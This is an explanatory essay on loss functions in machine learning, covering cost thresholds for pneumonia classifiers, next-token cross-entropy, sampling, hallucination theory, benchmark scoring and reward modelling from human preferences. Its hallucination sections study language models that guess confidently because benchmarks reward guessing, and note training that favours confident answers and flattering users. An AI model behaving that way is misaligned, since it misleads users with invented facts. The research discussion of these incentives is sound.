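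Consider a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for pneumonia. Let p be the probability of pneumonia, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and not treating has an expected cost of pM. Treating is therefore better when

p > F/(F + M).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for treatment is 0.5. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. Suppose three patients have probabilities of 0.4%, 3% and 60%. A doctor who weighs the two mistakes equally would treat only the third patient, while a doctor who uses the 99-to-1 ratio would also treat the second, and both could use the same model. If beds became scarce and the hospital lowered its ratio to 20 to 1, it could raise the threshold to 0.048 the same day without retraining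 the model.

With more than two options, the doctor picks the one with the lowest expected loss, as in the gorilla example. That option may not match the most probable diagnosis.

This approach needs accurate probabilities near the threshold. At 99 to 1, the threshold is 1%, so whether a patient gets treatment depends on whether the model estimates 0.5% or 2%, but the decision is the same at 30% and 90%. Checking a forecast of 1% also takes a lot of data, since a thousand such patients should include only about ten cases. Adjusting the threshold also can't supply information the model never learned. For example, it won't help a speech recogniser distinguish two words that it can't tell apart in a certain accent.

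### Training with the costs or adding them afterwards

Many engineers weight the training loss by how bad each mistake is, so that the model trains on the measure that matters to its users. If a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they multiply the loss on every pneumonia image by 99. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this weighting and found that it made predictions worse, even by the weighted measure.

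Engineers don't always get such weights from doctors. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, studied an influential pneumonia detector whose developers based the weights on how common pneumonia was in the dataset. Only 1.27% of the images showed it, so they gave it about 0.99 of the total weight, a ratio of about 78 to 1. If pneumonia had been ten times as common in the data, the same rule would have given a ratio of about 7 to 1, even though missing a case would have been just as dangerous for the patient. Caplin and colleagues think the danger of missed cases also influenced the developers' choice.

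Autor and colleagues used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of 14 diseases or with "no finding". They trained one set of neural networks on cross-entropy with a weight of 99 on a chosen disease and 1 on everything else. They trained another set on ordinary cross-entropy, then multiplied the disease's predicted probability by 99 and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. They did five training runs of each kind, each with 40 passes through the data. They repeated the comparison with a different type of network on two collections of small photographs, emphasising the hardest category in each, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

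They then scored both methods by the 99-to-1 loss on test images. The table gives the average over five runs, using the best point in each run.

| Emphasised category | Share of training data | Loss with weighted training | Loss with later adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
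| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

For pneumonia, adjusting afterwards did better than weighting in every run and after every pass through the data. In every other category except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones. Weighting every disease by its rarity also did worse (0.723) than adjusting afterwards (0.696).

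The effect on actual diagnoses was smaller. Autor and colleagues also calculated a score by counting correct classifications, with the same 99-to-1 weights. Later adjustment raised this score by 6% for pneumonia and 2% for pneumothorax, but left it unchanged to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration. The 27% reduction in loss for cats improved the score by only 0.1%, because most of the changes in probability were too small to change the label.

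Unadjusted predictions from ordinary training did worst on the pneumonia measure, so these results don't support ignoring costs. Even with the weights, the loss still penalises calling a pneumonia "infiltration" as heavily as calling the patient healthy. Autor and colleagues describe a more general loss with a separate weight for each confusion, and note that some misdiagnoses do less harm because they lead to similar treatment.

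### Why weighting might weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain their result by separating two tasks. A classifier has to learn to tell images apart, and it has to turn what it has learned into predictions. The weights in the loss lead to the right predictions for what the classifier has already learned. With a weight of 99, a true probability of 1% should become a prediction of 50%, 10% should become 92%, and 90% should become 99.9%. But once nearly every prediction is close to 100%, learning more about an image hardly changes the prediction or the loss.

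Suppose a model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of X-ray and gives pneumonia a 50% probability for both. With further training, it could learn that the true figures are 10% and 90%. Learning this would lower the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33 under ordinary cross-entropy, but only from 0.056 to 0.039 under the 99-to-1 loss, scaled so that the two weights average 1. The second reduction is less than a twentieth as large, so training does much less to teach the model the distinction. Making both weights larger wouldn't help in practice, because engineers would have to make each adjustment to the model smaller to compensate.

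The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A doctor with a threshold of 1% would treat a patient at 10% and a patient at 90% alike, so a loss that reflects how this doctor weighs mistakes should give little credit for telling them apart. Near the threshold, the weights slightly strengthen the incentive to tell patients apart. Learning to split a group of patients at 1% into two equal groups at 0.2% and 1.8% lowers the weighted loss by 0.0041 and the ordinary loss by 0.0037. Perhaps a network has to learn the obvious differences between sick and healthy lungs before the subtle ones, and weighted training rewards the first stage too little. Autor and colleagues say that weighted training might work best where the early learning is very easy.

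Another possible explanation is noise. Roughly 200 of about 64,000 training images showed pneumonia, and with a weight of 99 they carried about 23% of the total weight. A model that depends so heavily on a few images will pick up their peculiarities. A related statistical result, in the tradition of the Gauss–Markov theorem, is that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. Autor and colleagues reject this explanation because, if it were right, unweighted training should do better even without the later adjustment. That reply seems weak, since unadjusted probabilities would do badly on a 99-to-1 loss even if they were perfectly accurate. Their experiments don't clearly separate the two explanations, though both support the same advice.

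Earlier evidence was more neutral. Autor and colleagues report that Charles Elkan, who set out the theory of cost-based thresholds in 2001, suspected that adding costs to training would make little difference. Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that whether the final decision accounts for costs matters more than the stage at which engineers add them. When Caplin and colleagues trained a model only to tell pneumonia from everything else, they found that it learned less useful information if the weight on pneumonia was too high, and that nearly equal weights were better for almost any reasonable objective. But the follow-up paper describes the effect in this two-category task as economically small, so how much weighted training hurts may depend on the number of categories. The general pattern resembles Kiley's result that a central bank acting on a more symmetric loss than society's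 can do better by society's own measure.

### When training on the real cost helps

Researchers in decision-focused learning, a branch of operations research and machine learning, have often found the opposite. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022), Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas train a model on how much more the decisions based on its forecasts cost than the best decisions in hindsight.

Suppose a driver chooses each morning between a motorway and a back road. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. The back road takes 20 minutes on dry days, 26 after an hour of rain and 80 after two hours of rain, which floods the road. The three kinds of day are equally common. The driver's model can only fit a straight line to the back road's times.

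| Hours of rain | True time on back road | Line with least squared error | Line chosen for its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 26 | 42 | 25 |
| 2 | 80 | 72 | 40 |

With the least-squares line, the driver takes the motorway after an hour of rain and wastes four minutes. With the other line, the driver always takes the faster road, even though its squared error is more than four times as large. A straight line can't be right everywhere, and only the decision cost shows which errors are harmless. For example, the driver chooses the same road whether the flooded one is expected to take 40 minutes or 80.

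Elmachtoub and Grigas found gains of this kind in experiments on choosing routes and investment portfolios, particularly when the model had the wrong form for the data. Linear models trained on their loss tended to beat random forests, a much more flexible method trained in the ordinary way. Elmachtoub and Grigas could not minimise the decision cost directly because, like the mistake count, it jumps when a forecast changes the decision and is flat everywhere else, so they replaced it with a convex surrogate. In 2024 Mandi and colleagues compared eleven methods of decision-focused learning on seven problems, and none was best on all of them.

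Li and Kannan (2026), in *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems*, combine learning and optimisation mainly to save computing time. They update forecasts and decisions together for power generation and retail prices, but the forecasting model can still minimise an ordinary loss such as squared error. Their results therefore don't show whether training on the cost of decisions is better.

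The driver's problem and the X-rays differ mainly in what limits the model. The driver's line can't represent the truth however much data it gets, so it has to be wrong somewhere, and the decision cost puts the errors where they do least harm. If the model could store a separate time for each amount of rain, squared error would give 20, 26 and 80, and the driver would always choose correctly. A large neural network is closer to this second case, because it can represent good probabilities but has to learn them from limited data, and ordinary cross-entropy seems to make better use of that data. In 2023 Elmachtoub and other colleagues proved a version of this distinction for large samples, showing that forecasting first and deciding afterwards works better when the model can represent the truth, while training on decisions can work better when it can't.

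The X-ray classifier gives a probability for every diagnosis, so a hospital can decide later how much weight to give each kind of mistake. A shop can't do this if it has only a forecast of mean demand.

An engineer who isn't sure which situation applies can train the model both ways and compare the average cost of the resulting decisions on new data. The answer may change when the model does. A hospital that replaces a large network with one small enough to run on a portable scanner may then be in the driver's position, so it should repeat the comparison.

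## Next-word prediction: what cross-entropy asks of a language model

A language model is also a classifier, and its categories are the tokens that could come next in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical model has tens of thousands of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text (the corpus). At each position it assigns every token a probability, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next.

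The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If a model gives the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the sentence has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of about 4.6, the sum of 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61. Training can therefore treat each token as a separate case.

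The slope is also easy to compute. The network produces a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token occurred. If the model gave the token that occurred a probability of 0.7, training raises its score in proportion to 0.3, the gap between 0.7 and 1, and lowers the other scores in proportion to their probabilities.

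Probably the greatest convenience of next-word prediction is that nobody has to label the data. Each X-ray in the previous section needed a diagnosis, but in a text the next token is the label, so any page of writing can serve as training data.

### A comma and a drug dose

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If 30% of the texts that complete a sentence do so with a myth, the prediction with the lowest loss gives the myth a probability of 30%, because truth affects the loss only through its effect on what people write.

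The loss also gives every token the same weight. Suppose a model gives the correct dose in a medical text a probability of 0.5, and the corpus contains 50 commas for every dose. Making the model certain of the dose would reduce the loss by 0.69. Raising the probability of each comma from 0.50 to 0.51 would reduce it more, by 0.99 in total. A developer could give doses more weight, but would first have to find them in the corpus and decide how much they matter. A practical argument for equal weights is that nobody knows in advance which tokens will matter to the users of a general-purpose model.

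Log loss has no upper limit, so a model that isn't sure which unusual words fit a context does best to give all of them a little probability.

### Cutting off the tail

Suppose that at a certain kind of point in a sentence, one of five equally likely common words comes next 95% of the time, and one of 1,000 rare words comes next the other 5%. Only one of the rare words makes sense in any given sentence, and the model is too limited to work out which. Its average loss is lowest if it gives each common word 19% and each rare word 0.005%, which puts almost 5% of its probability on words that make no sense.

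Shrinking this tail to 0.1% would reduce the loss by 0.05 whenever a common word occurred and increase it by 3.9 whenever a rare word did. On average the loss would rise by 0.15 per token, so a model that only has to predict text should keep the tail. But developers also use the model to write, by drawing a token at random from its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. If every position were like this one, a passage of 100 tokens would contain about five nonsensical words, and only one in 170 such passages would contain none.

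*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) shows this conflict in n-gram models, an older kind of language model that counts how often each word follows each short phrase. Most combinations never appear in the corpus, so the model gives them zero probability, and the loss becomes infinite if one appears in a new text. Researchers therefore smooth the model by giving every word some extra probability. The unsmoothed model writes text that is coherent over short stretches, but a model smoothed evenly across all words writes nonsense. A single odd word creates a phrase that isn't in the corpus, and the smoothing alone then determines the probabilities for the next word.

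Always choosing the most probable text doesn't solve the problem either. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), by Ari Holtzman and colleagues, found that searching for the most probable continuation produces bland text or repetitive loops. It proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold, discards the rest and rescales. In the example above, a threshold of 0.9 would keep the five common words, since four of them add up to only 76%, and give each a probability of 20%. The discarded words would include the nonsense and the one rare word that would have fitted.

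Setting the cut-off therefore means deciding how much risk of nonsense to accept for more variety, a preference that the training loss does not contain. The best choice depends on the task. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) points out that searching for the most probable text is desirable in translation, where the source text constrains the output, while creative tasks may benefit from randomness.

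In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) explained why cutting off the tail works. They proved that discarding all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero. Errors in the tail arise partly because a network computes the scores for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every possible pattern of probabilities. They used this limitation to identify some tokens that must have a true probability above zero, without relying on a threshold. Their method beat the threshold methods when sampling stayed close to the most probable text.

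Other researchers changed the loss instead. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a penalty of −α log(1 − p) for each token the model should avoid, such as a word it has just used, where p is the token's probability and α sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is 0.69α at p = 0.5 and 2.3α at p = 0.9. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) supports Welleck and colleagues' argument that changing how a model samples doesn't repair the model, and reports that sampling methods failed to produce good text in tasks with a specific goal.

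### Why a pretrained model invents birthdays

A plausible false date is harder to spot than a nonsensical word. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce them even if the corpus contained no errors.

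Their proof turns the language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. If there are E possible false statements, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. To test the classifier, one draws half the statements from the corpus, which are all valid, and half at random from the false ones. If there are V valid statements, the theorem says that

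share of false statements the model generates ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the corpus.

The classifier can fail in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability at least 1/E, which is twice the statement's weight in the test. If it rejects valid statements, the model assigns each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model must assign the rejected statements as a group the same total probability as they have in the corpus, so whatever part of that total the valid ones don't receive must go to false ones.

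Suppose a corpus mentions 100 obscure people equally often, and the model has learned that each has a birthday but not the date. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 false ones. The model spreads its probability evenly over all 36,500, which puts each one just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The classifier therefore rejects every statement and is wrong half the time. With δ = 0, the theorem implies that at least 99.7% of the model's statements are false, and the actual figure is also 99.7%.

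A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict the corpus badly. If the model gives a group of statements less total probability than the group's share of the corpus, scaling that probability up reduces cross-entropy, so training tends to make the gap δ small. This argument applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text, not only to next-word prediction. Adding expressions of ignorance to the corpus doesn't prevent false statements. If writers say "date unknown" for 30% of obscure people, a calibrated model will do so about 30% of the time and invent dates for the others, because the phrase's frequency depends on what the writers knew, not on what the model has learned.

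For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the number of facts that appear only once indicates how often this will happen. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears nowhere else. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. If users' questions follow the same pattern, the model will lack the answer to about 20% of them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that it should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem subtracts several correction terms, so the rate it guarantees is lower. For a perfectly calibrated model, that rate is about 18% with 100 million mentions, but only about 8% with a million.

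They report that a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship. But the theorem gives only a minimum, and it doesn't explain some common hallucinations. Language models became notorious for inventing references, even though most books and articles appear many times in a corpus because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

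The definition of a hallucination has also changed. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defined truth only by what the source documents contain. A model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it made a statement that was absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer theorem lets the analyst decide which statements count as false.

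### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most tests count only correct answers. On these tests, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can't lower the score and might raise it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth grades answers from 1 to 10 and may give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points, fewer than the 5 or 6 it may give a fair answer with factual errors.

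The published version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer carried a fixed penalty, it would score higher only if the penalty were below about 0.08 points. Few people who look up facts would accept 56 more errors per 100 questions in exchange for fewer than five more correct answers.

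Their remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some national exams do, and to state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L).

The confidence target is the same kind of threshold as the one for treating pneumonia. A target of 75% requires a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The table shows what a model that is 60% sure should do.

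| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Ideally the penalty would match the harm from an error, but that harm varies from one question to the next. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in a student's homework. Since they consider it impractical to measure these harms, they accept somewhat arbitrary penalties, as long as the model is given them. Stating the penalty also allows one model to do well whatever the penalty is. If it is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores better depends on the penalty used. The scheme still penalizes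 all wrong answers to a question equally.

### Do models follow the stated penalty?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard. Under the safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Each table cell gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

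| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer using that measure would reject it. When the models were told the rules, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty. For the rule that told models to guess, however, Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers. Stating the rules also removed o4-mini's advantage over GPT-5-mini. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower ordinary accuracy had come from its caution.

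The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty evidently does not stop a model from answering too often if it overestimates its chance of being right.

These results show that the usual measure discourages a useful safeguard. They are weaker evidence that benchmarks are the main reason models still guess, because no one in the experiment trained a model on the new scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy, so developers can resist the incentive. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that weighs risks well only when given a threshold would still have to guess how cautious most users want it to be.

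*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning that gives a model credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Too much credit could keep a weaker model from learning to solve problems. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.5, a model with a 30% chance of solving each problem does best to abstain on all of them, and then it gets no more practice at solving them. A stronger model would still attempt many of the problems.

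*I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs in the prompt, along with appeals to humility and truthfulness, without changing the model. Even a plain instruction to abstain can work well. In a 50-question test of older models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that such an instruction reduced hallucinations to 0% in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both also abstained on 10% of the questions they could have answered. The paper's second test had 100 questions that all called for abstention, so a model that never answered anything would get full marks. Ordinary accuracy has the opposite fault of giving no credit for abstaining.

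### One answer or thousands of attempts

Developers often use cross-entropy again after pretraining, to fine-tune a model on worked examples. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can hurt performance when a model gets many attempts at a problem and a program, such as a proof checker, can recognise a correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to answer 12,000 competition mathematics problems without showing any reasoning. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that the model solved at least once.

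| Passes through the training problems | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training improved a model's first attempt but made it less useful to let the model try thousands of times. A model with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues found that the models had become overconfident. Each gave most of its probability to one answer, usually a wrong one, and repeated it across attempts.

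In the simplest example, two models each try to solve two problems. The first model always solves one problem and never the other, so it solves 50% however many attempts it gets. The second has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. With N attempts per problem it solves 1 − 0.9ᴺ of them on average, which is 10% with one attempt and passes 50% at seven attempts and 90% at 22.

Chen and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising success on the first attempt, but in this example the two measures favour different models. The first model gives the correct answer to the second problem a probability of zero, so its cross-entropy is infinite, while the second model's is 2.3 per problem. On new problems, cross-entropy would favour the model that spreads its probability across answers. The damage seems to come from repeated training on the same problems. The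 loss keeps falling until the model gives their answers a probability near 1, and the model then gives equally high probabilities to its answers on problems it hasn't seen. Late in the first pass, training on the easiest problems was already reducing performance over 256 attempts.

They propose replacing −log p with

−log(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ),

where p is the probability of the correct answer and N is the number of attempts. This is minus the logarithm of the chance of finding the answer at least once. If N is 1, it is ordinary cross-entropy. If N is 256 and the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, the chance of finding it is 92%, and the push to raise p further is only about a fifth as strong as under cross-entropy. At 5% there is practically no push left, so training concentrates on the problems that the model would otherwise miss.

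Training worked best when N was close to the number of attempts the model would actually get. When the model wrote out its reasoning, cross-entropy did less harm and the new loss helped less. After five passes, the model trained with cross-entropy solved 9.9% of problems on the first attempt and 60.9% within 64 attempts, compared with 7.8% and 64.3% for an approximate version of the new loss.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to write formal proofs, applying the loss to each step. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the best settings raised the success rate from 55.6% to 56.5% on theorems from a mathematical library and from 37.4% to 39.5% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. Combining five models trained with different settings, one of which was ordinary cross-entropy, raised the rates further, to 62.2% and 43.6%. With the same total number of attempts, the cross-entropy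 model alone reached 57.0% and 39.5%. Some models tended to produce long proofs and others short ones, so most of the benefit came from using several losses. Chow and colleagues had derived a similar objective for reinforcement learning in 2024.

Someone who asks a chatbot one question and can't check the answer would still be better off with the model that does best on the first attempt.

### How much later training can repair

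The usual defence of cross-entropy is that pretraining is only meant to learn the distribution of text, and developers add preferences later, for instance by training on human comparisons of answers. This resembles the case for estimating the probability of pneumonia first and choosing a threshold afterwards. Kalai and colleagues partly support this defence, since they call hallucinations inevitable only for models that have had no later training. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would predict ordinary text very badly, but developers don't need to keep cross-entropy low after pretraining.

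Progress since then also supports the defence. In a Russian news report, Vladimir Gubailovsky describes a Stanford study which found that the newest language models almost never invent references. Nearly half of the weaknesses in the study disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three got worse, including the tendency to flatter users.

But later training can't easily add what the model failed to learn in pretraining. If the corpus mentions a drug interaction only once, the model may miss it because pretraining gave that sentence no more weight than any other. Later training can teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked about the interaction, but it won't supply the missing information. A web search often can, provided the model detects the gap.

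To recognise gaps in its knowledge, a model needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be right, and later training can make that estimate worse. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but much less well after reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that later training can favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Unlike a hospital's adjustment to its threshold, which leaves the X-ray classifier's probabilities unchanged, later training changes the language model that produces the probabilities.

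The defence also assumes that cross-entropy is used only when the aim is to match the corpus, but fine-tuning often uses it to teach a model how to answer. If the example answers contain facts that the model doesn't know, the loss falls when the model states them anyway. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucinations at first and then increased them.

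## Training on human preferences and graded answers

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy requires examples of good answers. A request for a letter of condolence has no single correct answer to copy, but most people can say which of two drafts they prefer. Developers therefore collect comparisons, fit a scoring function to them, and train the language model to write answers with high scores. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

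The usual formula for the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The loss for each comparison is the logistic loss from the section on image classifiers, where the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score.

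In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this model to train agents from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. They estimated that 5,000 choices took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

The model is convenient because it needs only one number per answer, and its loss is smooth and convex in the scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that nobody has to rate an answer on an absolute scale. The loss also doesn't depend on who made each comparison, so a developer can pool the choices of thousands of people. Pooling treats their disagreements as random errors around a shared opinion.

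### How one score combines different opinions

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when people disagree and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank the answers by the share of comparisons each one wins. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score is the number of wins the model predicts for that answer minus its actual number of wins. At the lowest loss the slope is zero, so the two numbers are equal. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

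Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of people who prefer each answer to each of the others. Only differences between scores matter, so C's score is set to 0.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
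| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

The fitted scores rank B first and imply that 58% of people prefer it to A, although 60% prefer A. B leads because everyone prefers it to C, an answer that nobody ranks first.

If people compare only A and B, A wins. A still comes first if more than half of all comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore decide the winner without changing anyone's opinion.

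Paraphrases can have the same effect. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that these can change the fitted scores. If the example contained four versions of A that people liked equally, all four would score higher than B. One remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone must decide how to measure resemblance.

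Many developers first replace the judges' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. In the example, A then wins both its comparisons and comes first. This replaces the Borda count with a voting rule that ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, although the step looks like data cleaning.

B may well be the better choice, because it is nobody's last choice, whereas 40% like A least. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics think this can favour bland answers. The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, A would win.

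All of this assumes that each answer can have its own score. In practice, a neural network computes the scores, and raising one answer's score may raise others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a restricted model can score one answer below another even when everybody prefers the first. The driver's straight line in the section on image classifiers had a similar problem because it could not fit every kind of day at once. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can prevent such reversals.

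### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to a fifth of users and −1 to the rest. Its average value is 1.2, but an answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with one that doesn't, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

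They tested the theory on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone. Options of 0.8 or above were worth twice their number to half the judges and nothing to the rest. Under the theory, option 0.9 should get the same score as option 0.4, even though it is worth 0.9 on average. The fitted scores closely followed the theory.

Giving little weight to strong feelings can also be a safeguard, since a chatbot that catered to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer, the fitted scores normally rank answers by their average value, so the problem disappears.

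Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this loss of information can reduce average value. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses between answers according to a Bradley–Terry model based on those values, in which a number β multiplies the difference in value. If people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

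For example, suppose 19% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other 81% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The first group chooses A 99% of the time. The second group prefers B only weakly, so it chooses B 61% of the time. Overall, A wins half its comparisons with B, although its average value is 0.19 and B's is 0.08. Collecting more of these comparisons would not show that A's average value is more than twice B's.

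Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.34 at this value of β when there are many answers. Fitting scores and choosing the highest-scoring answer has a worse guarantee, but its distortion is at most about 5.5. Developers usually also limit, in some form, how far training can move the language model from its original behaviour. With such a limit, the distortion from fitting scores can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of selecting the pairs it has no upper bound.

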